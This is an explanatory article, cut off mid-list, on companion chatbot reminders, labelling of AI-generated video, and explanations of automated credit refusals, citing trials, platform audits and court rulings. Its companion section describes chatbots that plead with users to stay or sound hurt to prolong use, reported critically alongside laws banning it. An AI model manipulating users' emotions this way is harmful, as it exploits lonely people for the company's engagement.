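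Guingrich and Graziano, at Princeton University, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they reported on their relationships. The Replika group expressed a greater wish for company and support in the middle of the trial (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale after a week), but the difference was gone by the last day.

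The trial also measured how far people saw Replika as humanlike, for example whether they agreed that it was conscious of itself. This bears on the lawmakers' reasoning, because a reminder is supposed to work by weakening that impression. Three findings stand out:

- People who began with a stronger wish for company saw the chatbot as more human (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness at the start made no difference.
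- People who saw it as more human reported that it affected their relationships more (0.52).
- The effects they reported were mostly for the better. By day 21, the correlation between seeing Replika as human and reporting a positive effect was 0.71.

The last figure conflicts with the assumption that seeing a companion as human is harmful, but it may overstate the companion's benefits, since someone who is enthusiastic about Replika may rate it highly on every question. Seeing Replika as human had no significant link with scores on a separate scale of social health. People attributed some mental life even to the word games, and those who did reported more social benefit from them after a week. Because Guingrich and Graziano did not assign anyone to see Replika as more or less human, the trial cannot show what would happen if a notice changed that view.

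The people who most want someone to talk to are also the most inclined to see a mind in the chatbot. If a reminder works on anyone, it may work on them, but they are also the people it is most likely to hurt. This suggests why the two sides disagree so sharply.

A follow-up four weeks after the trial found that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). This is evidence against treating companions as addictive for everyone. But the participants were paid to try a companion and had not sought one out, so they may differ from people who download Replika when they feel lonely.

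A much larger trial gives lawmakers more support. Osmonbekov reports that researchers asked half of 12,365 French adults to hold personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days, while the others went on with their normal lives. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but reported more loneliness and depressive feelings and less satisfaction with life than the other group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. A trial of this size can detect effects far too small for the Princeton trial to find, so the two results may not conflict. Osmonbekov does not give the size of the differences, which could be slight.

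The French participants had been asked to talk to an AI chatbot, so they presumably knew what it was, but knowing this did not prevent the harm. This supports both lawmakers' worries about companionship with machines and critics' doubts about reminding users that a chatbot is not a person.

None of these studies directly tested a recurring reminder. Yin and colleagues varied the presumed author of a message, the four-week trial varied voice and topic, and the other two trials varied whether people chatted with a companion at all. Manoli and colleagues did not assign participants to different conditions. In February 2026, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo knew of no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment, and their predictions of harm are also inferred from research on other questions.

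A direct test would randomly assign people who already use a companion chatbot to receive New York's notice, a suggestion to take a break, both, or neither. California's old rule for minors combined the two messages, so even if children had chatted less under it, nobody could have told which message caused the change. Researchers would need to track distress and contact with friends as well as attachment, because a reminder could make people less attached but more miserable.

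### Changing the companion instead

Even a reminder that works covers only one of the things a user needs to understand. New York's notice doesn't mention memory or the company's interest in longer use. A fuller version could read: "This is an AI system. It saves what you tell it, and the company earns more if you subscribe." The law permits such additions because it requires only that the notice say the chatbot is not a person. It also sets a maximum interval between notices, so a company could show one early, in a calm part of the conversation, but could not postpone one that falls due while the user is in tears. People may well learn to skip a notice that appears every day, as they do the standard disclaimer under a chatbot's answers.

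Other designs change what the companion does, so they can work even if the user reads nothing.

| Design | What the user gains | Closest rule for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Easy exit | She can stop without an argument | California limits sessions to an hour and bars the chatbot from discouraging breaks |
| Control over memory | She decides what it keeps | California turns memory off unless a parent turns it on; New York limits the use of personal information |
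| No pleas to stay | Guilt does not keep her there | New York bars emotional appeals; California bars suggesting that the child needs to return often |

Letting users leave easily is the least contentious measure. If a user types that she is going to bed, the companion can wish her good night and stop. The company loses some minutes of use, but the user still gets everything she asked for. A time limit is cruder because it also ends conversations that are going well or in which a child is describing something serious.

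A ban on pleas to stay addresses the company's commercial interest more directly than an explanation could, because the user doesn't have to work out why the companion sounds hurt if it never pretends to be. The ban will be harder to enforce, since "talk to you tomorrow?" can be a courtesy or a tactic to bring the user back. California's wording, which covers suggestions that the child *needs* to return frequently, separates the two somewhat better than New York's ban on emotional appeals in general.

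Memory is the most difficult feature, because it makes a companion useful but also strengthens the user's attachment to it. Users would learn more about a companion's memory from a page that listed everything it had stored, with a button to delete each item, than from any notice. California's and New York's rules for minors don't take quite this form. California leaves the decision to a parent, while New York's limit applies whatever the child or parent wants.

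The New York limit could also cause harm. As written, it covers information about a minor's physical or mental health and makes no exception for safety. If a boy mentions a nut allergy on Monday and asks for a biscuit recipe on Tuesday, the chatbot is not allowed to use what he told it. The same applies if he talked about hurting himself. California's law avoids this because its definition of memory excludes information necessary for the child's safety.

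These designs still need testing. Neither the four-week trial nor the Princeton trial varied how easily people could leave, what the companion remembered or whether it asked them to stay. A company could easily test the exits by changing how the companion responds to "good night" for half its users, then comparing how long both groups stay and how they feel a month later.

Most of the new limits also apply only to users under 18, while the Replika users Manoli and colleagues surveyed were 39 on average. In New York, an adult whose age the company has confirmed gets a daily notice that her companion is not human, but the companion is still allowed to tell her that it will miss her.

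## Labelling generated video

Someone watching a ten-second video on her phone often can't tell whether a camera recorded it or an AI system generated it, whereas users of a companion chatbot generally know that it is software. The video may be a deepfake, a realistic AI-made video, image or sound recording of someone saying or doing something they never said or did. She may believe in a crime that nobody committed if she trusts it, but she may also dismiss footage of a real crime if she suspects every video.

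Labels can help viewers avoid both mistakes if they understand the labels' limits. An "AI-generated" label describes how a video was made, not whether its message is true, and many generated videos have no label.

### From the generator to the feed

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters generated a clip with Sora, a video app that OpenAI had just released. They posted it to eight large social platforms and followed what happened to it (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). OpenAI marked Sora's clips with a visible logo, an invisible watermark and signed provenance data, which is attached to a file and records how it was made and edited.

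The logo on Sora videos was the word "Sora" moving across the picture. Viewers can see it without special software. But free websites that erased it appeared within weeks of the launch, according to The Decoder, and some paying users could download clips without it. A logo also proves little by itself, because people can paste one onto real footage to discredit it.

An invisible watermark is a faint pattern that the generator adds to the picture or sound, which people don't notice but the right software can detect. Google's SynthID is one example. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive when someone removes a visible logo or saves the clip in another format. In five tests by NewsGuard, Google's chatbot Gemini recognized images from Google's own generator every time, even though the visible mark had been removed. A match is good evidence that a particular company's system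 made the file. Without a match, the clip may still have come from another company's system, or heavy editing may have damaged the pattern.

The provenance data followed a standard called Content Credentials. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The standard works roughly like this:

1. The generator writes a record of which tool made the file, when, and whether it used AI.
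2. It computes a short code from the file's contents. Any change to the file would produce a different code.
3. The company signs the record and the code with a secret digital key.
4. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature and compute the code again.

If both match, the named company issued this record for this exact file. The record on the Post's clip included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". Altering the record breaks the signature, but anyone can delete it by saving an image as a new file without the record, as AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, points out. A missing record is of limited use as a warning sign, because few viewers would think to look for one and older footage has none either.

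All eight platforms deleted the record from the clip. Only YouTube labelled the clip, putting the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that people had to click to open. The invisible watermark may have survived, but at the time only OpenAI had the software to read it.

Checking has since become easier. In May 2026 OpenAI announced wider use of Content Credentials and SynthID, along with a tool that lets anyone check a file, AI Productivity reports. TikTok is previewing a similar tool for videos of up to 100 megabytes, according to the European Broadcasting Union. These tools suit a journalist better than someone scrolling through a feed, who would have to suspect the clip, save it and guess which company's tool to try. General chatbots are a poor substitute. In a NewsGuard test described by The Decoder, ChatGPT failed to spot 92% of Sora clips without the logo, even though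 OpenAI makes both products.

### How often the label appears

Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran a larger test around the same time. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%.

In 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools for a second audit. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the most, at 67% each. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit. Whether a file got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device that uploaded it and the platform that received it. For example, Meta's generator did not seem to attach Content Credentials, although Meta sits on the steering committee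 of the coalition behind the standard.

The audits tested the platforms under fairly easy conditions, with files from well-known companies that had promised to help people identify AI content. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that adds no marks, or remove the marks from a video before posting it.

*AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026) reports that during 2026 YouTube made its labels more prominent and began to label some realistic AI videos whose creators had not disclosed the use of AI. TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI content and has labelled more than a billion videos, according to *TikTok AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026), but that total does not show how many generated videos it missed. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2 December 2026) reports that Instagram was placing more of the responsibility on creators.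 This approach relies on creators being willing to disclose, so it does not work for people who post hoaxes.

### What viewers can conclude from a missing label

Suppose a feed contains 1,000 videos, of which 200 are AI-generated, and the platform labels 60 of the 200. That is 30%, close to the rate in Indicator's first audit. Of the 940 unlabelled videos, 140 are AI-generated, or about 15%. A viewer who knew only the make-up of the feed would estimate a 20% chance that any given video is generated, and seeing no label should lower her estimate only to about 15%.

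The result depends on how much of the feed is generated and how much of that the platform catches.

| Feed of 1,000 videos | Generated | Labelled | Unlabelled | Generated but unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% generated, 30% of those labelled | 200 | 60 | 940 | 140 (15% of unlabelled) |
| 20% generated, 67% of those labelled | 200 | 134 | 866 | 66 (8%) |
| 59% generated, a third of those labelled | 590 | 197 | 803 | 393 (49%) |

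The last row is a rough guess at what a new TikTok user might see. It combines the labelling rate from Indicator's second audit with a count by the video software company Kapwing. Southern (2026) reports in *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* that Kapwing classed 59% of the videos TikTok recommended to a fresh account as "AI slop", about three times the rate on YouTube. In a feed like this one, an unlabelled video is about as likely to be generated as not, though an established user's feed may look quite different.

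Better labelling reduces this problem but can make the remaining fakes more convincing. Suppose that ten of the 200 generated videos are hoaxes whose makers removed every mark, and the platform labels the other 190. Only ten of the 810 unlabelled videos, about one in 80, would then be generated. Viewers would have good reason to trust unlabelled videos, so they would be more likely to believe the hoaxes.

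Researchers disagree about whether labelling some content makes viewers think the rest is genuine. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warn of this "implied authenticity" effect, based on earlier research into fact-checking labels. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, cite studies with the opposite result, in which warnings about AI content reduced trust in both true and false information. In their own experiment, a deepfake warning also made people trust the video's introductory voiceover less.

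Neither team can settle the question, because each participant saw only one post or video. A better test would show people a feed in which only some of the fakes had labels, and measure their trust in unlabelled real videos and unlabelled fakes separately.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has imposed two main labelling duties for generated video, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain. The company that provides a generator must mark the generated video in a machine-readable form. An organization that uses a generator to make a deepfake must tell people that the content is artificial. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, this second label must appear when people first see the video and be noticeable without special tools. Works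 that are evidently artistic or satirical get a lighter version of the rule.

Generators already on the European market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These rules do not cover everyone who makes or shares a clip. An American company that uses a deepfake of a celebrity in an advertisement shown in Europe has to label it, but a teenager who makes the same clip for fun does not, because the labelling duty excludes personal, non-professional use. A platform that only distributes other people's videos is not responsible under the Act either. The Commission "strongly encouraged" such companies to preserve the marks, but by its interpretation, a platform that deleted the provenance data from someone else's clip, as all eight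 did in the Post's test, would not breach Article 50. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The machine-readable mark also does not directly help most viewers. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a provider can fully comply while a friend who receives the marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. It helps only if a platform or app reads it and displays the result.

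Since 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free tool for checking files. An amendment that the governor signed in October 2025 also requires large platforms to make "conspicuously available" any data indicating that AI generated or altered a file, The Washington Post reported. It also bars them from knowingly deleting provenance data that follows a recognized standard. Both rules for platforms take effect on 1 January 2027.

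The Act would therefore have covered the step where the Post's clip lost its record. It would not help with a clip whose maker deleted the record before posting, because the platform would have nothing to display. It also does not require the person who posts a deepfake to label it, whereas Article 50 requires this of organizations.

### Viewers who know that the video is fake

A label may not undo a video's effect, even if every viewer sees it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this, with 175, 275 and 223 people. The researchers made their own videos so that no participant could have seen them before.

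In the first two experiments, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. An actor recorded the scene, and the researchers replaced his face with another man's to make the deepfake. In a control version, noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. The third experiment, in Britain, used a video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing that someone had seen her eating a burger. AI software generated the video from a three-minute recording of an actor telling an unrelated story.

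Before watching the deepfake, some people read a warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Afterwards, everyone rated whether the person was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), and explained their rating. The midpoint was "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer for someone whose only evidence is a fake confession. The table shows how many people judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

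| Experiment | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, with warning | Confession drowned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe | Not tested | 53% (40 of 75) | 12% (12 of 100) |
| 2: bribe | 86% (32 of 37) | 47% (16 of 34) | 10% (5 of 48) |
| 3: burger | 88% (49 of 56) | 56% (28 of 50) | Not tested |

The warning considerably reduced the video's influence, but about half of the viewers still relied on it, even among those who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the third experiment, 15 of 30 did the same.

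The second experiment also tested a general warning, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos".

| Warning before the deepfake | Average rating of guilt | Average rating that the video was fake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| General | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.88 |

The general warning lowered guilt ratings about as much as the specific one, but it didn't make people more likely to think the video was fake. It also lowered the guilt ratings of people who saw the real recording, from 2.18 to 1.49. Like a standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, it made people warier without helping them tell good evidence from bad. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using general warnings.

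One objection to these experiments is that John Carter is fictional. Some participants may have treated his confession as part of the plot, just as people watching a crime film consider the villain guilty even though an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they can't rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested such confusion. The effect was also fairly mild. The average guilt rating after a specific warning was between 0.62 and 1.04, where 1 means "maybe yes".

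Spearing and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, followed this up with two experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. People read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. Some first read a warning that the video was a deepfake and its content "likely to be false". The warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt in both experiments, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who saw no video.

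The second experiment also introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, a warning and the unflattering introduction removed only about half of the video's effect, compared with the flattering introduction and no warning. One explanation is that people dislike gaps in a story. Participants knew that someone had driven away from the accident, and the fake witness supplied the only suspect. If so, a correction that named the real driver might work better than a warning, but for many deepfakes there is no alternative account to offer. The warning's phrase "likely to be false" also left some room for belief.

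These participants were still judging fictional people. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study that used real politicians instead. Hameleers and colleagues tested more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathizing with the people who had stormed the US Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants.

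Viewers found both fakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinions of the two politicians still fell, especially among supporters. A fact-check straight after the video made people believe it even less but did not repair the politician's reputation. General advice on spotting false news had almost no effect. However, the damage had largely faded by the end of the week, and the American video did not make people more sympathetic to the riot. The fakes were crude by current standards, with voice actors and small visual glitches, so a more plausible one might do more lasting harm.

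### What the label should tell people

A label can describe how someone made the content or warn that it may mislead. Wittenberg and colleagues compared the two approaches in a 2023 study of 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. The study used images rather than videos, but platforms use similar labels for both.

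Every label reduced belief in the post's claim. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" had the smallest effect, reducing belief by 0.14 standard deviations, while "False" reduced it by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. All three effects are small compared with how much people's answers typically differ, which is what a standard deviation measures. The AI label had no reliable effect on whether people said they would share the post, while the other labels made them somewhat less willing. In the second experiment, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image "could mislead people" reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

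The combined label therefore looks like the best choice for a harmful fake, but is much harder to apply. Software can add "AI-generated" when it finds a watermark or a signed record, but someone has to examine the claim before adding "could mislead people".

The plain AI label can also mislead. Every image in these experiments was misleading, so any loss of belief was an improvement. But a teacher who generates an accurate animation of a volcano gets the same label as a hoaxer. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which the label made both true and false news headlines seem less accurate, because readers assumed that AI had invented the whole story. A more detailed label, such as "AI animation of a real process", would be fairer to the teacher.

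An AI label matters more on a video presented as evidence than on a written argument. PsyPost reports an experiment in which 92% of participants believed a label stating who or what had written a political message, but the label did not change how persuasive the message was. That need not mean the label failed, since an argument can be equally good whoever wrote it. A video of a confession, however, is evidence only if the person really confessed.

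### When people doubt real footage

Clark and Lewandowsky also put their specific warning on the real recordings, as a platform might do by mistake. In the second experiment, the share of people who judged Carter guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. In the third, it fell only from 83% to 79%, which could easily be chance. So a false label can make people discount real evidence, though it did not always do so.

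Such mistakes could be common even with an accurate detector. If a platform's software wrongly labels 1% of the 800 real videos in the earlier example, it mislabels eight, one of which might be a bystander's film of a police beating. With the 60 correct labels, that makes 68 labelled videos, of which about one in eight is real.

*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* describes the "liar's dividend", in which someone dismisses a genuine video as a deepfake because it embarrasses them. This excuse doesn't depend on labels, and it becomes more believable as the public hears more about deepfakes.

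Viewers judging a video for themselves often look for visual flaws. Among the people in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments who recognized the flagged deepfake as fake, more mentioned something in the video than mentioned the warning. But flaws are an unreliable guide. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, found that flaws left by deepfake software made an educational video less credible, as did a ghostly double image added to a genuine recording. Someone who judges by flaws may reject a real witness's blurry video and accept a fake without visible flaws, and generators keep getting better at avoiding them.

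Signed provenance data may be more useful for showing that real video is real than for exposing fakes, because news agencies want to keep the record of how their video was made and hoaxers want to delete it. Cameras can sign their recordings just as generators can, and Sony and Nikon belong to the coalition behind Content Credentials. An intact record from a camera is good evidence that the camera made the recording, but the scene could still have been staged.

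But signed records work only if platforms preserve them, and they could leave people without a signing camera worse off. Arosha Bandara, who studies AI labels at Britain's Open University, told the Post that the "potential dystopia" is having to mistrust all video until someone authenticates it. A witness would then struggle to convince anyone if she had filmed on an old phone, or had deleted the record for fear that it might identify her.

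### Labelling or removal

The case for labels is that most viewers have no better way to tell that a video is generated. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second and third experiments, the specific warning cut the share of people who relied on the fake confession by 39 and 32 percentage points. Labels also let honest creators publish generated satire or films without misleading viewers. The AI label in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments hardly affected people's willingness to share a post, so creators who disclose their use of AI may lose little of their audience.

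The same result is discouraging if the purpose is to stop a hoax from spreading. Because so many warned viewers were still influenced, Clark and Lewandowsky suggest considering removing or banning deepfakes as well. Removal protects everyone who has not yet seen the video, but it requires the platform to judge which videos are harmful, and a broad rule would take down parody along with fraud. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, likewise argues that transparency can help democracies but cannot address the wider threats to them by itself.

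The two measures suit different videos. For a generated cat or an animated volcano, a small label is enough, because little harm follows if some viewers miss it. For a fabricated confession by a real person, a platform could remove the video or at least cover it with a notice that people must dismiss before watching. Wittenberg and colleagues mention such covers as a way to reach people who overlook a small label, though people who watch anyway may still be influenced. Speed also matters, because even if the damage mostly fades within a week, as it did for Pelosi and Buma, a candidate whose fake confession appears the day before the vote has no time to recover.

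## Explaining a bank's refusal of credit

Someone whose bank refuses her a loan can't ignore the decision the way a viewer can ignore a video she doubts. Many lenders use software to estimate how likely an applicant is to default. The loan officer may see the estimate, but the applicant usually learns only the decision and perhaps a reason for it.

She may want an explanation for any of four purposes:

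- to understand the decision
- to spot an error in the data
- to contest the decision
- to qualify next time.

These purposes call for different information. If the bank's file wrongly records a missed payment, she needs to see that record. If the file is correct, a target, such as how much debt to pay off, may be more useful to her. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes the last two purposes by whether they aim to change a past decision, as contesting does, or a future one, as does "recourse", the usual term for advice on how to qualify.

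An applicant may accept a refusal based on somebody else's unpaid bill because they trust the lender's system too much. If they trust it too little, they may dismiss a sound refusal, borrow elsewhere at a higher rate and be unable to repay.

### One refusal, several true explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the applicant's details that would have reversed the decision. Suppose a bank calculates

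score = 2 × (income in thousands of euros) − (debt ratio in percent) + 20 if there are no missed payments.

The debt ratio is the share of income that goes on repaying debts, and the pass mark is 75. An applicant earns €45,000, has a debt ratio of 40% and has a missed payment on file. Her score is 90 − 40 + 0 = 50, so the bank refuses her. Any of these changes would have been enough:

| Change | New score |
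|---|---|
| Debt ratio of 15% | 90 − 15 + 0 = 75 |
| Income of €57,500 | 115 − 40 + 0 = 75 |
| Income of €50,000 and debt ratio of 25% | 100 − 25 + 0 = 75 |
| No missed payment and debt ratio of 35% | 90 − 35 + 20 = 75 |

All four explanations are true, and the bank chooses which to give. It can't just pick the smallest change, because there is no obvious way to compare a 25-point change in debt ratio with a €12,500 change in income. A bank that sells loans for paying off other debts might prefer to mention the debt.

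The choice matters most if the missed payment was recorded by mistake. An applicant who hears only about her debt ratio may spend years lowering it to 15% and never learn of the false record. Correcting the record would raise her score to 70, which is still too low, but she would then need to lower her ratio only to 35%.

Counterfactuals can also set the wrong target. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that they often ignore how one detail affects another, as income affects savings. This applicant spends €18,000 a year on her debts. If her income rises while her repayments stay the same, her debt ratio falls too, and she will pass at about €54,200 instead of €57,500. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites a further objection, that a counterfactual tells people what to achieve but not how, as when this applicant is told to earn €12,500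 more.

With this formula, going beyond the target always helps, but with a complex model it may not. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes an applicant who is told that her account balance is too low. She will naturally assume that any higher balance would do, but a complex model might approve her at €3,000 and refuse her at €4,000. The paper proposes adding a card with an interpretation that is valid for the model used. The card could state, for instance, whether every balance above the target would also pass.

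A counterfactual explanation does not guarantee that the bank will approve a later application. If the bank raises its pass mark to 80 before the applicant reapplies, a debt ratio of 15% will no longer be enough.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading case on what this phrase means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough.

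CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company had already given her a score and a statement that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data, and it replied that a trade secret exempted it from adding to this. An Austrian court decided in 2019 that the information was not enough. The company provided nothing more, yet the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, considered the duty fulfilled. CK went to court again.

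The second court noticed that the information showed CK to have very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by the court thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, her score on each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted the same. The company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

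In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company had used, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judges suggested that a national court could accept a counterfactual, which explains how far different personal data would have changed the result.

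The bank in the worked example might therefore write: "We used your income, your debt ratio and a missed payment recorded in March. With a debt ratio of 15% or less, you would have qualified." The first sentence lets the applicant notice a false record, and the second gives her a debt ratio to aim for. She could understand the second sentence on its own, but it would not help her contest the missed payment. Since the Court described contesting the decision as a main purpose of the right, a counterfactual alone seems a poor way to satisfy that right.

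If the company's actual assessment of CK differed from the one it gave her, the ruling also lets her see the actual one and have the difference explained. A clear explanation that doesn't match the real decision could do more harm than no explanation, because it would lead her to contest the wrong thing.

A company cannot refuse to explain a decision just by citing a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, or would expose other people's data, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR.

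The companies' worry has some basis, because counterfactuals can reveal a formula. An applicant who learns that she would qualify with either a debt ratio of 15% or an income of €57,500 can work out that the bank treats an extra €1,000 of income like a debt ratio two percentage points lower. A court could protect the formula by letting the bank disclose the three factors and only one counterfactual, but the applicant would then depend on the bank to choose one that is useful to her.

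The right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. According to Mondaq, the Court held in an earlier case, *SCHUFA* (2023), that a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A scoring company therefore can't avoid the duty merely by leaving the final step to its client. The right may not apply, however, if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence. As the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains, the Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the case, so its ruling in CK's case did not settle the dispute.

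### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. According to *Circular 2023-03* (2023) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, the explanation must be specific, include the main reasons, and accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. These explanations are meant to help people correct mistakes and improve their credit, and to expose discrimination.

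Our applicant might receive a notice listing her debt ratio, her income and her missed payment. She could use it to spot a false record, but not to work out how much her finances would have to change for the bank to approve her.

American lenders also have some choice about which reasons to give, because the "principal" reason depends on whom they compare the applicant with. Compared with someone who earns €50,000, has a debt ratio of 20% and has missed no payments, she loses 10 points for income, 20 for debt and 20 for the missed payment. Compared with someone who earns €70,000, has a debt ratio of 35% and has missed no payments, she loses 50 points for income, 5 for debt and 20 for the missed payment. Her income is the least important reason in the first comparison and the most important in the second.

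US lenders that use machine learning remain fully responsible for giving specific, accurate reasons when they refuse credit, although the guidance on this duty has changed. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) addressed lenders whose algorithms were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the law behind it stayed in force. The agency issued a new circular a year later, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*.

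The EU's AI Act will add duties for companies that build or use credit-scoring systems, which it treats as high-risk. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force a few days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For now, people in the EU who want a refusal explained have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### What one person's reasons cannot show

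A lender can give every applicant accurate reasons and still treat a group unfairly. Suppose the bank starts deducting ten points from anyone who has lived at the same address for less than two years. An applicant who fails because of this rule can learn the reason, and even that she would have been approved had she lived there for two years. But she can't tell from her own case whether the rule mostly affects recent immigrants, or whether it predicts defaults at all.

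To find out, somebody has to compare many applicants. In this invented example, each group contains 700 people who would repay a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 700 | 700 |
| Approved | 560 | 420 |
| Refused | 140 (20%) | 280 (40%) |

The bank is twice as likely to refuse good applicants if they are from group B. It could have given all 420 people it refused true and specific reasons without any of them learning of this disparity.

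Comparing approval rates alone can mislead, because one group may have lower incomes or larger debts, so the table includes only people who would repay. A real lender cannot make this table, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can instead compare applicants with similar finances, or look at defaults among those it approved. If approved borrowers from group B default much less often than those from group A, the lender may be holding group B to a stricter standard. This is only a sign of bias, because the average borrower in a group may differ from the people near the pass mark. Investigators can also submit two applications that differ only in the applicant's group, but this would not detect the address rule, which does not use the applicant's group.

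These comparisons require data on people's group membership, which lenders often lack or may hesitate to collect. The amendment to the AI Act makes this somewhat easier in Europe by extending the legal basis for some processing of personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

American policy has moved the other way. Since 1977 Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had referred to an "effects test", also known as disparate impact. Under this test, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking rule that hurt a protected group without adequate justification, even if the lender meant no harm. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the CFPB published a rule in April 2026 removing the test, effective 21 July.

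According to KPMG (2026), the CFPB argues that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" characteristics such as race, and that this phrase does not refer to an action's effects. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) objects that Congress, the courts and regulators had taken the opposite view for 50 years. Fair-housing and community groups and two firms sued over the rule on 27 May 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. They did not request a preliminary injunction to stop it from taking effect, though National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* quotes a prediction that the court would delay it anyway.

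KPMG notes that the rule does not change other federal and state laws on disparate impact, including the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. None of the changes Cooley lists affects the duty to give reasons for a refusal, so an American refused a car loan can still find out that her address counted against her. But if the rule stands, she can no longer use Regulation B to challenge the lender's use of addresses solely on the ground that it has an unjustified effect on her group.

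### Whether people judge explained decisions well

Giving reasons can serve two different ends. It can make a decision seem fairer, or it can help people recognize when the decision is wrong. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied the first. They wrote fictional cases in which a computer made a decision that went against someone, such as refusing a loan or a promotion, and tested four kinds of explanation:

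- how much each factor counted for or against the person
- how far each factor would have to change to reverse the decision
- a similar person from the past and what happened to them
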